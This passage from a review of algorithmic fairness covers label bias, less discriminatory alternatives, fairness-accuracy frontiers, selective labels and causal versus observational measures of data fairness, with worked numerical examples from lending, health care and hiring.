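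Ceccon and colleagues ran a more direct test by adding known biases to training data and measuring the models on unaltered test records. To add label bias, they changed some of the disadvantaged group's positive outcomes to negative. They then measured the equal opportunity gap in the models' decisions. The census and COMPAS rows below are for logistic regression, and the X-ray row is for a deep network.

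| Data and group | AUC for predicting group | Original labels | 20% changed | All changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, sex | 0.998 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.48 |
| Census income, sex | 0.93 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.55 |
| COMPAS, race | 0.69 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Census employment, race | 0.68 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

The same label bias had a large effect where features predicted group well and little effect where they did not. Changing a share s of group 0's positive outcomes to negative lowers D(x) by s × P(Y = 1, G = 0 | X = x), which reduces the score of everyone with features x, whatever their group. If the features barely distinguish the groups, both groups' scores fall by similar amounts, so the bias adds little to the gap between them.

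Differences between datasets could have other causes, so Ceccon and colleagues also removed, one at a time, the features most correlated with group membership. In the census income data, label bias had less effect on the gap as the remaining features became worse at predicting sex. This supports the explanation more strongly than the comparison of datasets does.

Ceccon and colleagues found that underrepresentation had much less effect. Across eight combinations of dataset and group, removing 80% of the disadvantaged group from the training data changed the equal opportunity gap by at most 0.03. Removing the group entirely raised the gap from 0.08 to 0.21 for sex in the census income data, but lowered it from 0.36 to 0.29 for marital status. They conclude that researchers have overemphasised underrepresentation.

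That conclusion probably holds when features predict outcomes in much the same way in both groups and the model is simple enough to learn the relationship from one group's records. Chen and colleagues found the opposite with book reviews, where adding reviews of women's books greatly reduced the error for those books. Predicting ratings from text involves many more features than most of Ceccon and colleagues' tabular datasets contain, so the size of each group's sample matters more.

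Ceccon and colleagues also suggest that when 20% of a group's positive labels are wrong, it may be better to leave the group out of the training data. The evidence for this advice is weak. The equal opportunity gap was smaller without the group in six of eight comparisons, but in five of those six the change was smaller than its standard deviation.

### Less discriminatory alternatives

The bank can avoid a gap in its model even when D has one, by choosing a different model. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) describes how US disparate-impact doctrine makes this choice a legal question. A plaintiff first shows that a policy affects groups differently. The firm may reply that the policy serves a legitimate business need. The plaintiff can then propose a less discriminatory alternative, a policy that meets the need equally well with a smaller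 disparity.

*Inference for an Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (Liu and Molinari, 2024) provides a statistical test for such alternatives. It represents each possible model by its average loss in each of the two groups, such as the share of wrong decisions. A model lies on the frontier if no other model using the same features can reduce either group's loss, or the gap between the two losses, without increasing another of these three quantities. If the test rejects the hypothesis that a firm's model lies on the frontier, that is evidence that a better alternative exists. The paper also estimates how far a model is from the fairest point on the frontier.

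Liu and Molinari measure fairness by the difference between the groups' losses, not between their scores. For the four kinds of borrower, the best rule with a cut-off of one half approves everyone with V = +1 and misclassifies 28.5% of each group. Since borrowers with the same features repay equally often in both groups, this rule is the most accurate possible for each group. The frontier is therefore a single point with no difference in losses, although the parity gap in D is 0.140. An auditor cannot infer from a gap in D that improving fairness by this measure would make the model less accurate.

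*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) extends the method to lenders that observe repayment only for applicants they approved. For some ways of measuring loss, the observed data can show that a yes-or-no rule is not on the frontier, whatever the missing outcomes are. The paper then constructs a single alternative that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, regardless of which refused applicants would have repaid.

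Firms may argue that different outcome rates make a disparity inevitable. A perfect classifier would approve everyone who will repay, so its approval rates would differ as much as the repayment rates do. Laufer and colleagues calculate when this argument works. They define utility as the true positive rate minus λ times the false positive rate, where λ is the relative cost of false positives. An alternative with no disparity and at least equal utility exists if and only if the current model's utility is at most

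1 − min[ n₁/n₊ , λn₀/n₋ ] × (r₁ − r₀)

where n₁ and n₀ are the sizes of the groups, n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of people with positive and negative outcomes, and r₁ and r₀ are the groups' outcome rates, with r₁ the higher. For the four kinds of borrower, with λ = 1, the limit is 1 − 0.14 = 0.86. The best decisions that U and V allow have a utility of only 0.43. Unequal repayment rates are therefore no excuse for a disparity in this bank's decisions. Chen and colleagues' proposition about noise has a similar limitation, because it rules out equal errors only for the best possible model.

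The theorem includes alternatives that no bank could build, since it counts every way of choosing people, even ways that depend on outcomes the features cannot predict. Laufer and colleagues say their result does not mean a zero-disparity model is always available or easy to find. The excess-error bound is more informative for scores because it depends on the bank's features.

Laufer and colleagues tested a simple search for models with less disparity. They trained 10,000 versions of each model by resampling the training data or changing the random seed. They then sampled up to 100 of these at a time, chose the one with the smallest disparity on one set of records, and measured its disparity on another. In the census income data, the search reduced the disparity of a decision tree by 0.045, of a logistic regression by 0.017, and of a random forest by 0.006 or 0.010, depending on the method.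 The random forest's utility rose slightly and the logistic regression's fell. In a smaller German credit dataset, the search produced no significant reduction in disparity.

With 100 candidates in the census data, the search chose, between 30% and 73% of the time, the model with the lowest disparity on the second set. A firm that searches in good faith will therefore often reject a model that later turns out to be less discriminatory. Laufer and colleagues argue against penalising firms for this.

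In *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025) retrained models on samples of 3,000 records from income, employment and mortgage datasets. The highest and lowest disparities among the retrained models were often about 20% apart, while accuracy usually varied by less than 5%. These ranges compare the extremes among thousands of models, so a typical pair would differ much less. But the pattern is consistent with the excess-error bound, in which the gap can change with the square root of the lost accuracy. For the four kinds of borrower, a 0.001 increase in the Brier score is enough to reduce the gap by 0.038.

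Since a firm could go on retraining forever, Hays and colleagues also provide a rule for when to stop. After t models, the chance that the next one will beat the best so far is at most

1 − ( (t − 1)/α + 1 )^(−1/(t − 1))

and this limit holds for every t at once with probability 1 − α. With 61 models and α = 0.05, the chance is at most 11%. If the smallest disparity so far is 0.05, the next model can be expected to reduce it by no more than 0.11 × 0.05, or about 0.006. The firm stops when this figure falls below the ratio of the cost of training a model to the value it places on reducing disparity. In the experiments, the actual gain from each new model fell to hundredths of a percent after about 60 models.

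The certificate covers only the training method the firm searched. A bank that retrained a model with U many times might correctly stop searching without ever trying a model based on V alone. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) addresses part of this problem by searching both across and within model types, using mortgage lending as its example.

A developer can also impose a limit on disparity directly. *Fairness-aware Bayes optimal functional classification* (Hu, Xue and colleagues, 2025) derives the most accurate classifier under such a limit. If the best unconstrained classifier already meets the limit, it is the solution. Otherwise, the solution gives each group its own cut-off. Applying these cut-offs requires knowing each person's group, which US lenders generally may not use in credit decisions.

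### Unfair models from fair data

A model can also be unfair when its data show no gap. In the population where both groups repay 60% of the time, a perfect model with a cut-off of one half approves all of group 1 but only two-thirds of group 0. By Shome and colleagues' own measure, this contradicts their claim that a model cannot be biased against a group if its training data are unbiased. *Faces of Fairness* (2025), which examines facial expression datasets, states that a model's architecture or training can introduce bias that was not in the data.

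Small training samples can also cause a parity gap. In the earlier example, U had no effect on repayment, but 6% of the models trained on 400 borrowers had a gap of at least 0.05. A developer is unlikely to notice such a gap from the model's accuracy, because under the excess-error bound it requires an excess Brier score of only 0.0017, while the margin of error for a Brier score measured on 2,000 people in that population is about 0.009.

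An unrepresentative sample can create a gap that collecting more data in the same way will not remove. Suppose again that U has no effect, but the bank has lost half of its records of defaults by borrowers with U = +1. In the remaining records, people with U = +1 seem to repay more often. A model that learns these records perfectly will have a parity gap of about 0.08 among applicants.

Errors in training can also help one group and hurt the other. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney, 2025) studies a developer who must use one linear model for two groups and has decided how much weight to give each group's errors. With limited data, the developer's overall loss may rise only slightly while one group's error rises a lot and the other's falls.

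Suppose a model has a single feature, whose best coefficient is 1 for group 0 and 3 for group 1. The feature has the same variance in both groups, and the developer weights the groups equally. The best shared coefficient is then 2, and each group's excess error is 1. Now suppose that, by chance, the feature's variance in group 0 is 50% larger in the sample than in the population. The fitted coefficient moves to 1.8. Group 0's excess error falls to 0.64 and group 1's rises to 1.44, while their average rises only from 1 to 1.04.

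This type of error grows with the difference between the groups' coefficients. Fallah and colleagues therefore recommend that a lender collect repayment data on a similar number of borrowers from each group when the characteristics that predict default differ markedly between groups. A lender that can learn the distribution of applicants' characteristics from another source, such as its full pool of applications, avoids this error. It can instead collect more records from the group whose errors it weights more heavily or whose outcomes are noisier.

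## Whether recorded data can show that a process is unfair

A data-level interval can have 95% coverage and still mislead an auditor, because it covers the disparity in the recorded distribution. For example, a hospital wants to know how ill its patients are, but its records may show only what their treatment cost. A bank wants to know whether each loan applicant would repay, but it may have repayment records only for the applicants it approved.

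### Costs in place of needs

Many American health systems use algorithms to choose patients for extra care. Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) studied one that ranked patients by their predicted health costs, which tend to rise with illness. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* (2026) explains that Black patients had lower costs because they had less access to care, so the algorithm systematically underestimated their needs. Correcting this would have raised the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5% (also cited in *Ethical Issues of Digital Twins for Personalized Health Care Service*). The finding comes from one algorithm at one academic medical centre.

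*A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* calls this problem label bias, the use of a biased proxy for the outcome the developer ideally wants to predict. Testing the algorithm against its own labels would not have revealed the problem. According to *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* (2025), the algorithm predicted cost equally well for Black and white patients.

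Data-level inference can fail in the same way. Suppose patients in group 1 have high costs if their need is medium or high, while patients in group 0, who find it harder to see a doctor, have high costs only if their need is high.

| Need | Share of group 1 | Share of group 0 | High costs in group 1? | High costs in group 0? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 70% | 40% | No | No |
| Medium | 20% | 30% | Yes | No |
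| High | 10% | 30% | Yes | Yes |

In each group, 30% of patients have high costs. If Y means high costs and the features predict it perfectly, the raw gap, the parity gap, the equal opportunity gap and the conditional mutual information are all zero. Yet 60% of group 0 and only 30% of group 1 have medium or high need. A hospital that gave extra care to high-cost patients would reach all the patients with medium or high need in group 1 but only half of those in group 0.

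An auditor can see this only with a better measure of need. The 2025 paper tests a tool called AEquity, which is meant to use a small sample to find the least biased of several recorded outcomes. The test used 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data, and compared total costs, avoidable costs and active chronic conditions. Such a tool can only choose among the outcomes in the records. A count of diagnosed conditions is probably closer to need than cost is, but it too depends on whether a patient has seen a doctor.

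### Outcomes recorded for only some people

A lender only learns whether people repay if it lends to them. *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data* (Kallus and Zhou, 2018) lists similar cases. Bail courts only observe whether defendants flee if they release them, and child welfare agencies train their tools on the cases that caseworkers chose to investigate.

Kallus and Zhou show that a model corrected using such records can still be unfair. Suppose a lender sets a separate cut-off for each group so that the model approves 80% of the past borrowers in each group who repaid. If earlier loan officers were stricter with group 0, its past borrowers are unusually strong, and a cut-off based on them is too high for the rest of the group. Among all applicants who would repay, the model might approve 75% of group 1 but only 60% of group 0. The model would then have an equal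 opportunity gap of 15 percentage points, although the lender's records show none. Kallus and Zhou call this residual unfairness, and prove that under certain conditions it harms the same group that the earlier decisions harmed.

They illustrate it with New York City's stop-and-frisk policy, under which police stopped and searched pedestrians. They trained a model to predict which suspects were carrying a weapon, then adjusted it to target 11% of the innocent people stopped in each racial group. To estimate its effect on the whole city, they reweighted the records to match each precinct's population by race. The estimated share of innocent people targeted remained 11% for white residents but rose to 14% for Black, 15% for Black Hispanic and 20% for white Hispanic residents.

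Kallus and Zhou had no records of people the police did not stop, so to calculate these figures they assumed that within a precinct and racial group, the people stopped resembled everyone else. This is a strong assumption because the features include 30 reasons for suspicion, which are presumably more common among people whom officers chose to stop. The study is better evidence that residual unfairness can occur than of how large it was in New York.

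Selection also distorts the parity gap in D. In the original example of the four kinds of borrower, suppose loan officers approved everyone with U = +1 and a random quarter of those with U = −1. Within each kind, approved borrowers repay as often as refused applicants would have, so the records give the right values of D(x). But the mix of kinds differs between approved borrowers and all applicants, so the parity gap among approved borrowers is 0.103 instead of 0.140. The bank can correct this by counting each record with U = −1 four times.

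Reweighting works here because officers relied only on recorded facts. The outcomes are therefore missing at random, meaning that approval is unrelated to repayment among people with the same features and group. Suppose instead that officers approved everyone in group 1 but interviewed the applicants in group 0, and so refused half of those who would have defaulted. In the records, 60% of group 0 and 57% of group 1 repay, so group 0 looks safer. The recorded parity gap is only 0.054, and reweighting by features and group raises it only to 0.090. The bank would need information about the refused applicants to get closer to the true gap.

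An auditor may only be able to give a range of possible values, not a single estimate, when decision-makers know more than the records show. Byun, Sam and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Fairness under Unobserved Confounding*, study whether medical treatment reaches high-risk patients equally often in each group. High-risk patients are those who would die without treatment, which nobody can observe once a patient has been treated. They estimate this risk from records made before the treatment existed, assuming that people with the same features faced the same risk afterwards.

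Suppose that 90 of 100 patients are high-risk, meaning they would die without treatment, and that doctors treat 50 of the 100. Only 10 patients are not high-risk, so at least 40 of the 50 treated patients are. The treatment rate among high-risk patients is therefore between 44% (40 of 90) and 56% (50 of 90), whichever patients the doctors choose.

The range is much less informative when deaths are rare. For Paxlovid, an antiviral drug for COVID-19, the data ruled out almost nothing until Byun and colleagues added a limit on the doctors' hidden knowledge. They assumed that, among patients with the same recorded features, those who would die and those who would not had chances of treatment that differed by at most a factor γ. Under this assumption, high-risk Black patients had a lower treatment rate than high-risk white patients for any γ up to 1.11, and than high-risk Asian patients for any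 γ up to 1.21.

Data cannot reveal γ, so Byun and colleagues compared it with the effect of a recorded condition. Diabetes changed the chance of treatment by a factor of at most 1.09. They conclude that only a hidden factor more influential than diabetes could explain the disparities away. That is reasonable, but 1.11 is barely above 1.09, and doctors may well have responded more strongly to how ill a patient looked than to diabetes. The evidence for the disparity between Black and Asian patients is more robust. Both results also hold only if the risk of death stayed the same for people with the same features, which is hard to guarantee in a pandemic with new variants.

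### Features that result from group membership

Even with correct outcomes for everyone, the analyst has to choose the features. Marital and relationship status, which partly reveal a person's sex, accounted for almost all of the parity gap in the census data. Asemota and Hooker attribute the higher incomes of married people largely to joint rather than personal income. If this is right, Y partly measures household income, so the census example also has a label problem.

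Rudoler and colleagues suggest using conditional mutual information to compare sets of features. In their simulation, five of the 30 features influenced both group and outcome. They added these five one at a time, simulating 200 datasets at each step, and the estimates fell towards zero.

An institution could use the same procedure to find the features that account for a disparity, but finding them does not show that the disparity is fair. In the simulation, features determine people's group. With sex or race, group membership mostly influences the features. For example, a married man is recorded as a husband because he is a man. A feature that results from group membership can carry the effects of unfair treatment, and including it will reduce the conditional mutual information just as effectively.

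The records cannot distinguish these cases. Suppose U stands for owning a home, and consider two histories that could have produced the four kinds of borrower:

- Earlier lenders refused mortgages to group 0, so fewer of its members own homes.
- The groups are the residents of two districts, and home owners tend to move to the district of group 1.

Both histories can give the same distribution of U, V, group and repayment. In each, the parity gap is 0.140 and the conditional mutual information is zero, but only the first involves unfair treatment. An auditor could not determine which history was true, even with an infinite sample.

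### The causal position

Tang, Zhang and Zhang address this problem in their 2023 review, *What-is and How-to for Fairness in Machine Learning*, by defining fairness in data causally. Their example is a music school that admits violinists using records from earlier years. Whether earlier committees discriminated is a separate question from whether this year's committee judges applicants without bias. Tang and colleagues argue that anyone who tests predictions against recorded outcomes implicitly assumes that the records are "clean", meaning fair by whatever standard the auditor has chosen. They therefore want auditors to examine the data first.

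The analyst draws a diagram of which variables influence which. There is no direct discrimination if changing a person's group only along the direct arrow from group to outcome would leave the chance of each outcome the same. There is no indirect discrimination if the same is true when the change acts only along the paths through features that the analyst considers unacceptable, such as a postcode that stands in for race.

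These definitions separate the two histories. If lenders denied mortgages to group 0, then group affects home ownership, which affects repayment. An analyst who considers that path unacceptable will find an indirect effect of 0.140. If home owners instead moved, assigning someone to the other district would change neither home ownership nor repayment, so the effect is zero. The difference comes entirely from the diagram, which the analyst has to justify from history or an experiment.

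Tang and colleagues acknowledge that a correct diagram is not enough to determine what is unfair. In one of their examples, a basketball player's sex affects height, height affects position, and position affects points scored, a path they consider potentially acceptable. The diagram has the same shape if nationality affects favourite colour, which affects reckless driving, but that path may be objectionable. They also warn against using the diagram for outcomes to judge a model's predictions. In the basketball example, sex affects points only through height, but a model trained on sex, height and position may use sex directly.

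Rudoler and colleagues reply that their approach is more flexible because it avoids causal assumptions. Asemota and Hooker had conceded in 2025 that the ideal claim about data fairness is causal. But since nobody can reassign a person's race or sex, they thought it more reasonable to study something that can change, such as how others perceive a person's race.

Rudoler and colleagues can estimate a gap with few assumptions, but they give up any claim about why it exists or whether unfair treatment caused it. The name "data fairness" therefore overstates what they measure, which is an observed disparity. Tang and colleagues can make claims about discrimination, but they give up much of the ability to check them, and a confidence interval for a causal effect does not include the error from drawing the wrong diagram. A bank needs the diagram if it is accused of having caused a disparity in its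 borrower data, but not if it only wants to know whether the disparity exists.

### What people deserve

Experimenters can change the race that an employer perceives. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) randomly assigned Black-sounding or white-sounding names to fictitious résumés and sent them in response to American job advertisements. Zhang, Ying and Miao (2026), in *Identifying the desert decision rule to assess and achieve fairness*, reanalysed the 4,870 résumés. Employers called back 9.65% of the applicants with white-sounding names and 6.45% of those with Black-sounding names, a difference of 3.2 percentage points (95% interval 1.7 to 4.7). Because the names were assigned at random, nothing else on the résumés can explain the difference. This is strong evidence of unfair treatment, and it doesn't require a causal diagram.

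Zhang and colleagues want to go further and estimate which decisions people deserved. They call the decision that a person's actions, efforts or abilities merit the "desert decision". Nobody observes it, and the recorded decision is an imperfect measure of it. They make three main assumptions:

- People with the same relevant features deserve a favourable decision equally often, whatever their group.
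- Errors run in one direction. Nobody in the disadvantaged group gets a favourable decision without deserving it, and nobody in the advantaged group misses out on a deserved one.
- Some additional fact, such as the quality of a résumé, affects what people deserve but not how often employers treat them unfairly.

A small example shows how these assumptions lead to an answer. Suppose employers call back the following shares of applicants.

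| Résumé quality | Group 0 (disadvantaged) | Group 1 (advantaged) |
|---|---|---|
| Lower | 10% | 28% |
| Higher | 20% | 46% |

In group 0, all call-backs are deserved, and discrimination removes the same fraction of deserved call-backs at both levels of quality. Better applicants in this group receive call-backs 20% of the time and weaker ones 10%, so better applicants must deserve a call-back twice as often. In group 1, all refusals are deserved, and favouritism removes the same fraction of deserved refusals at both levels. Better applicants in this group receive refusals 54% of the time and weaker ones 72%, so better applicants must deserve a refusal three-quarters as often. Both conditions hold only if 20% of weaker applicants and 40% of better ones deserve a call-back. Employers have then refused half of the deserving applicants in group 0 and called back 10% of the undeserving ones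 in group 1.

Other assumptions fit the same four numbers. If employers favour nobody but discriminate by different amounts against weaker and better applicants, the deserved rates could be 28% and 46%. If group 1 has better qualifications that the records omit, every decision could be deserved. The method tests some consequences of its assumptions, for example that group 0 never has the higher rate at the same quality, but these numbers pass that test under all three sets of assumptions.

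Zhang and colleagues measure unfairness by the share of decisions that differ from the deserved ones. For the real résumés they estimate 1.61%, with an interval from 0.85% to 2.36%. This is almost exactly half the difference in call-back rates, which is expected because, under the first two assumptions, the difference is the rate of undeserved refusals in one group plus the rate of undeserved call-backs in the other, and random assignment gave each group half of the résumés. The estimate therefore interprets the 2004 result but adds hardly any new evidence, and it does not depend on the assumption about résumé quality.

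That assumption affects how the unfairness is divided into discrimination and favouritism. Zhang and colleagues found little favouritism towards white applicants. Discrimination was also near zero for many applicants, but in a cluster of roughly 100 to 200, they estimated that a deserving Black applicant would be refused about 60% of the time. Almost everyone in the cluster had applied to be a sales representative. The estimate is a useful lead for further study, but it would change if employers pay less attention to the extra honours and experience on a Black applicant's résumé.

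In simulations with 4,000 records where the assumptions held, the proposed method ranked a randomly chosen deserving person above a randomly chosen undeserving one 82% of the time, compared with 60% for an ordinary model trained on recorded decisions. The ordinary model was much better at predicting the recorded decisions. When the errors that the second assumption rules out occurred 10% of the time, coverage of the interval for overall unfairness fell to 84%.

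Zhang and colleagues accept that some readers may consider the desert decision "metaphysical or unverifiable", but the idea makes clear what an auditor has to assume before treating a recorded decision as unfair. The desert decision can replace the biased label only if those assumptions are credible, and they are far more credible for résumés with randomly assigned names than for a bank's loan files.

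### Which problems a model audit shares

| Measure | Wrong outcome labels | Missing outcomes for refused people | Auditor's choice of features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's gap in scores or selection rates | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Model's equal opportunity gap | Distorts it | Can distort it | No effect |
| Parity gap in D | Distorts it | Can distort it | Changes it |
| Conditional mutual information | Distorts it | Can distort it | Changes it |

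An audit of selection rates doesn't use outcomes, so errors in recorded outcomes cannot affect it. It does need records of everyone the model assessed, including the people it refused. Error rates, calibration and the equal opportunity gap all use recorded outcomes, so faults in those records affect them. Audits of reoffending scores probably have this problem, because arrest data come disproportionately from heavily patrolled areas, as Kallus and Zhou note.

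The parity gap is more vulnerable to errors in the recorded outcomes at data level than at model level, because those outcomes define D. The targeted learning correction does not help, since it moves the estimate towards the recorded outcomes even when they are wrong.

Because the developer has already chosen the features, that choice matters less in a model audit. It still matters when the auditor adjusts for legitimate differences, as Huang and Hooker did for the risk of insuring drivers in different areas.

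A measure that does not use outcomes also cannot show whether equal treatment is fair. In the hospital example, an audit of the cost-based programme would correctly find that it enrols 30% of each group, but the programme would still leave out half of the group 0 patients with medium or high need.
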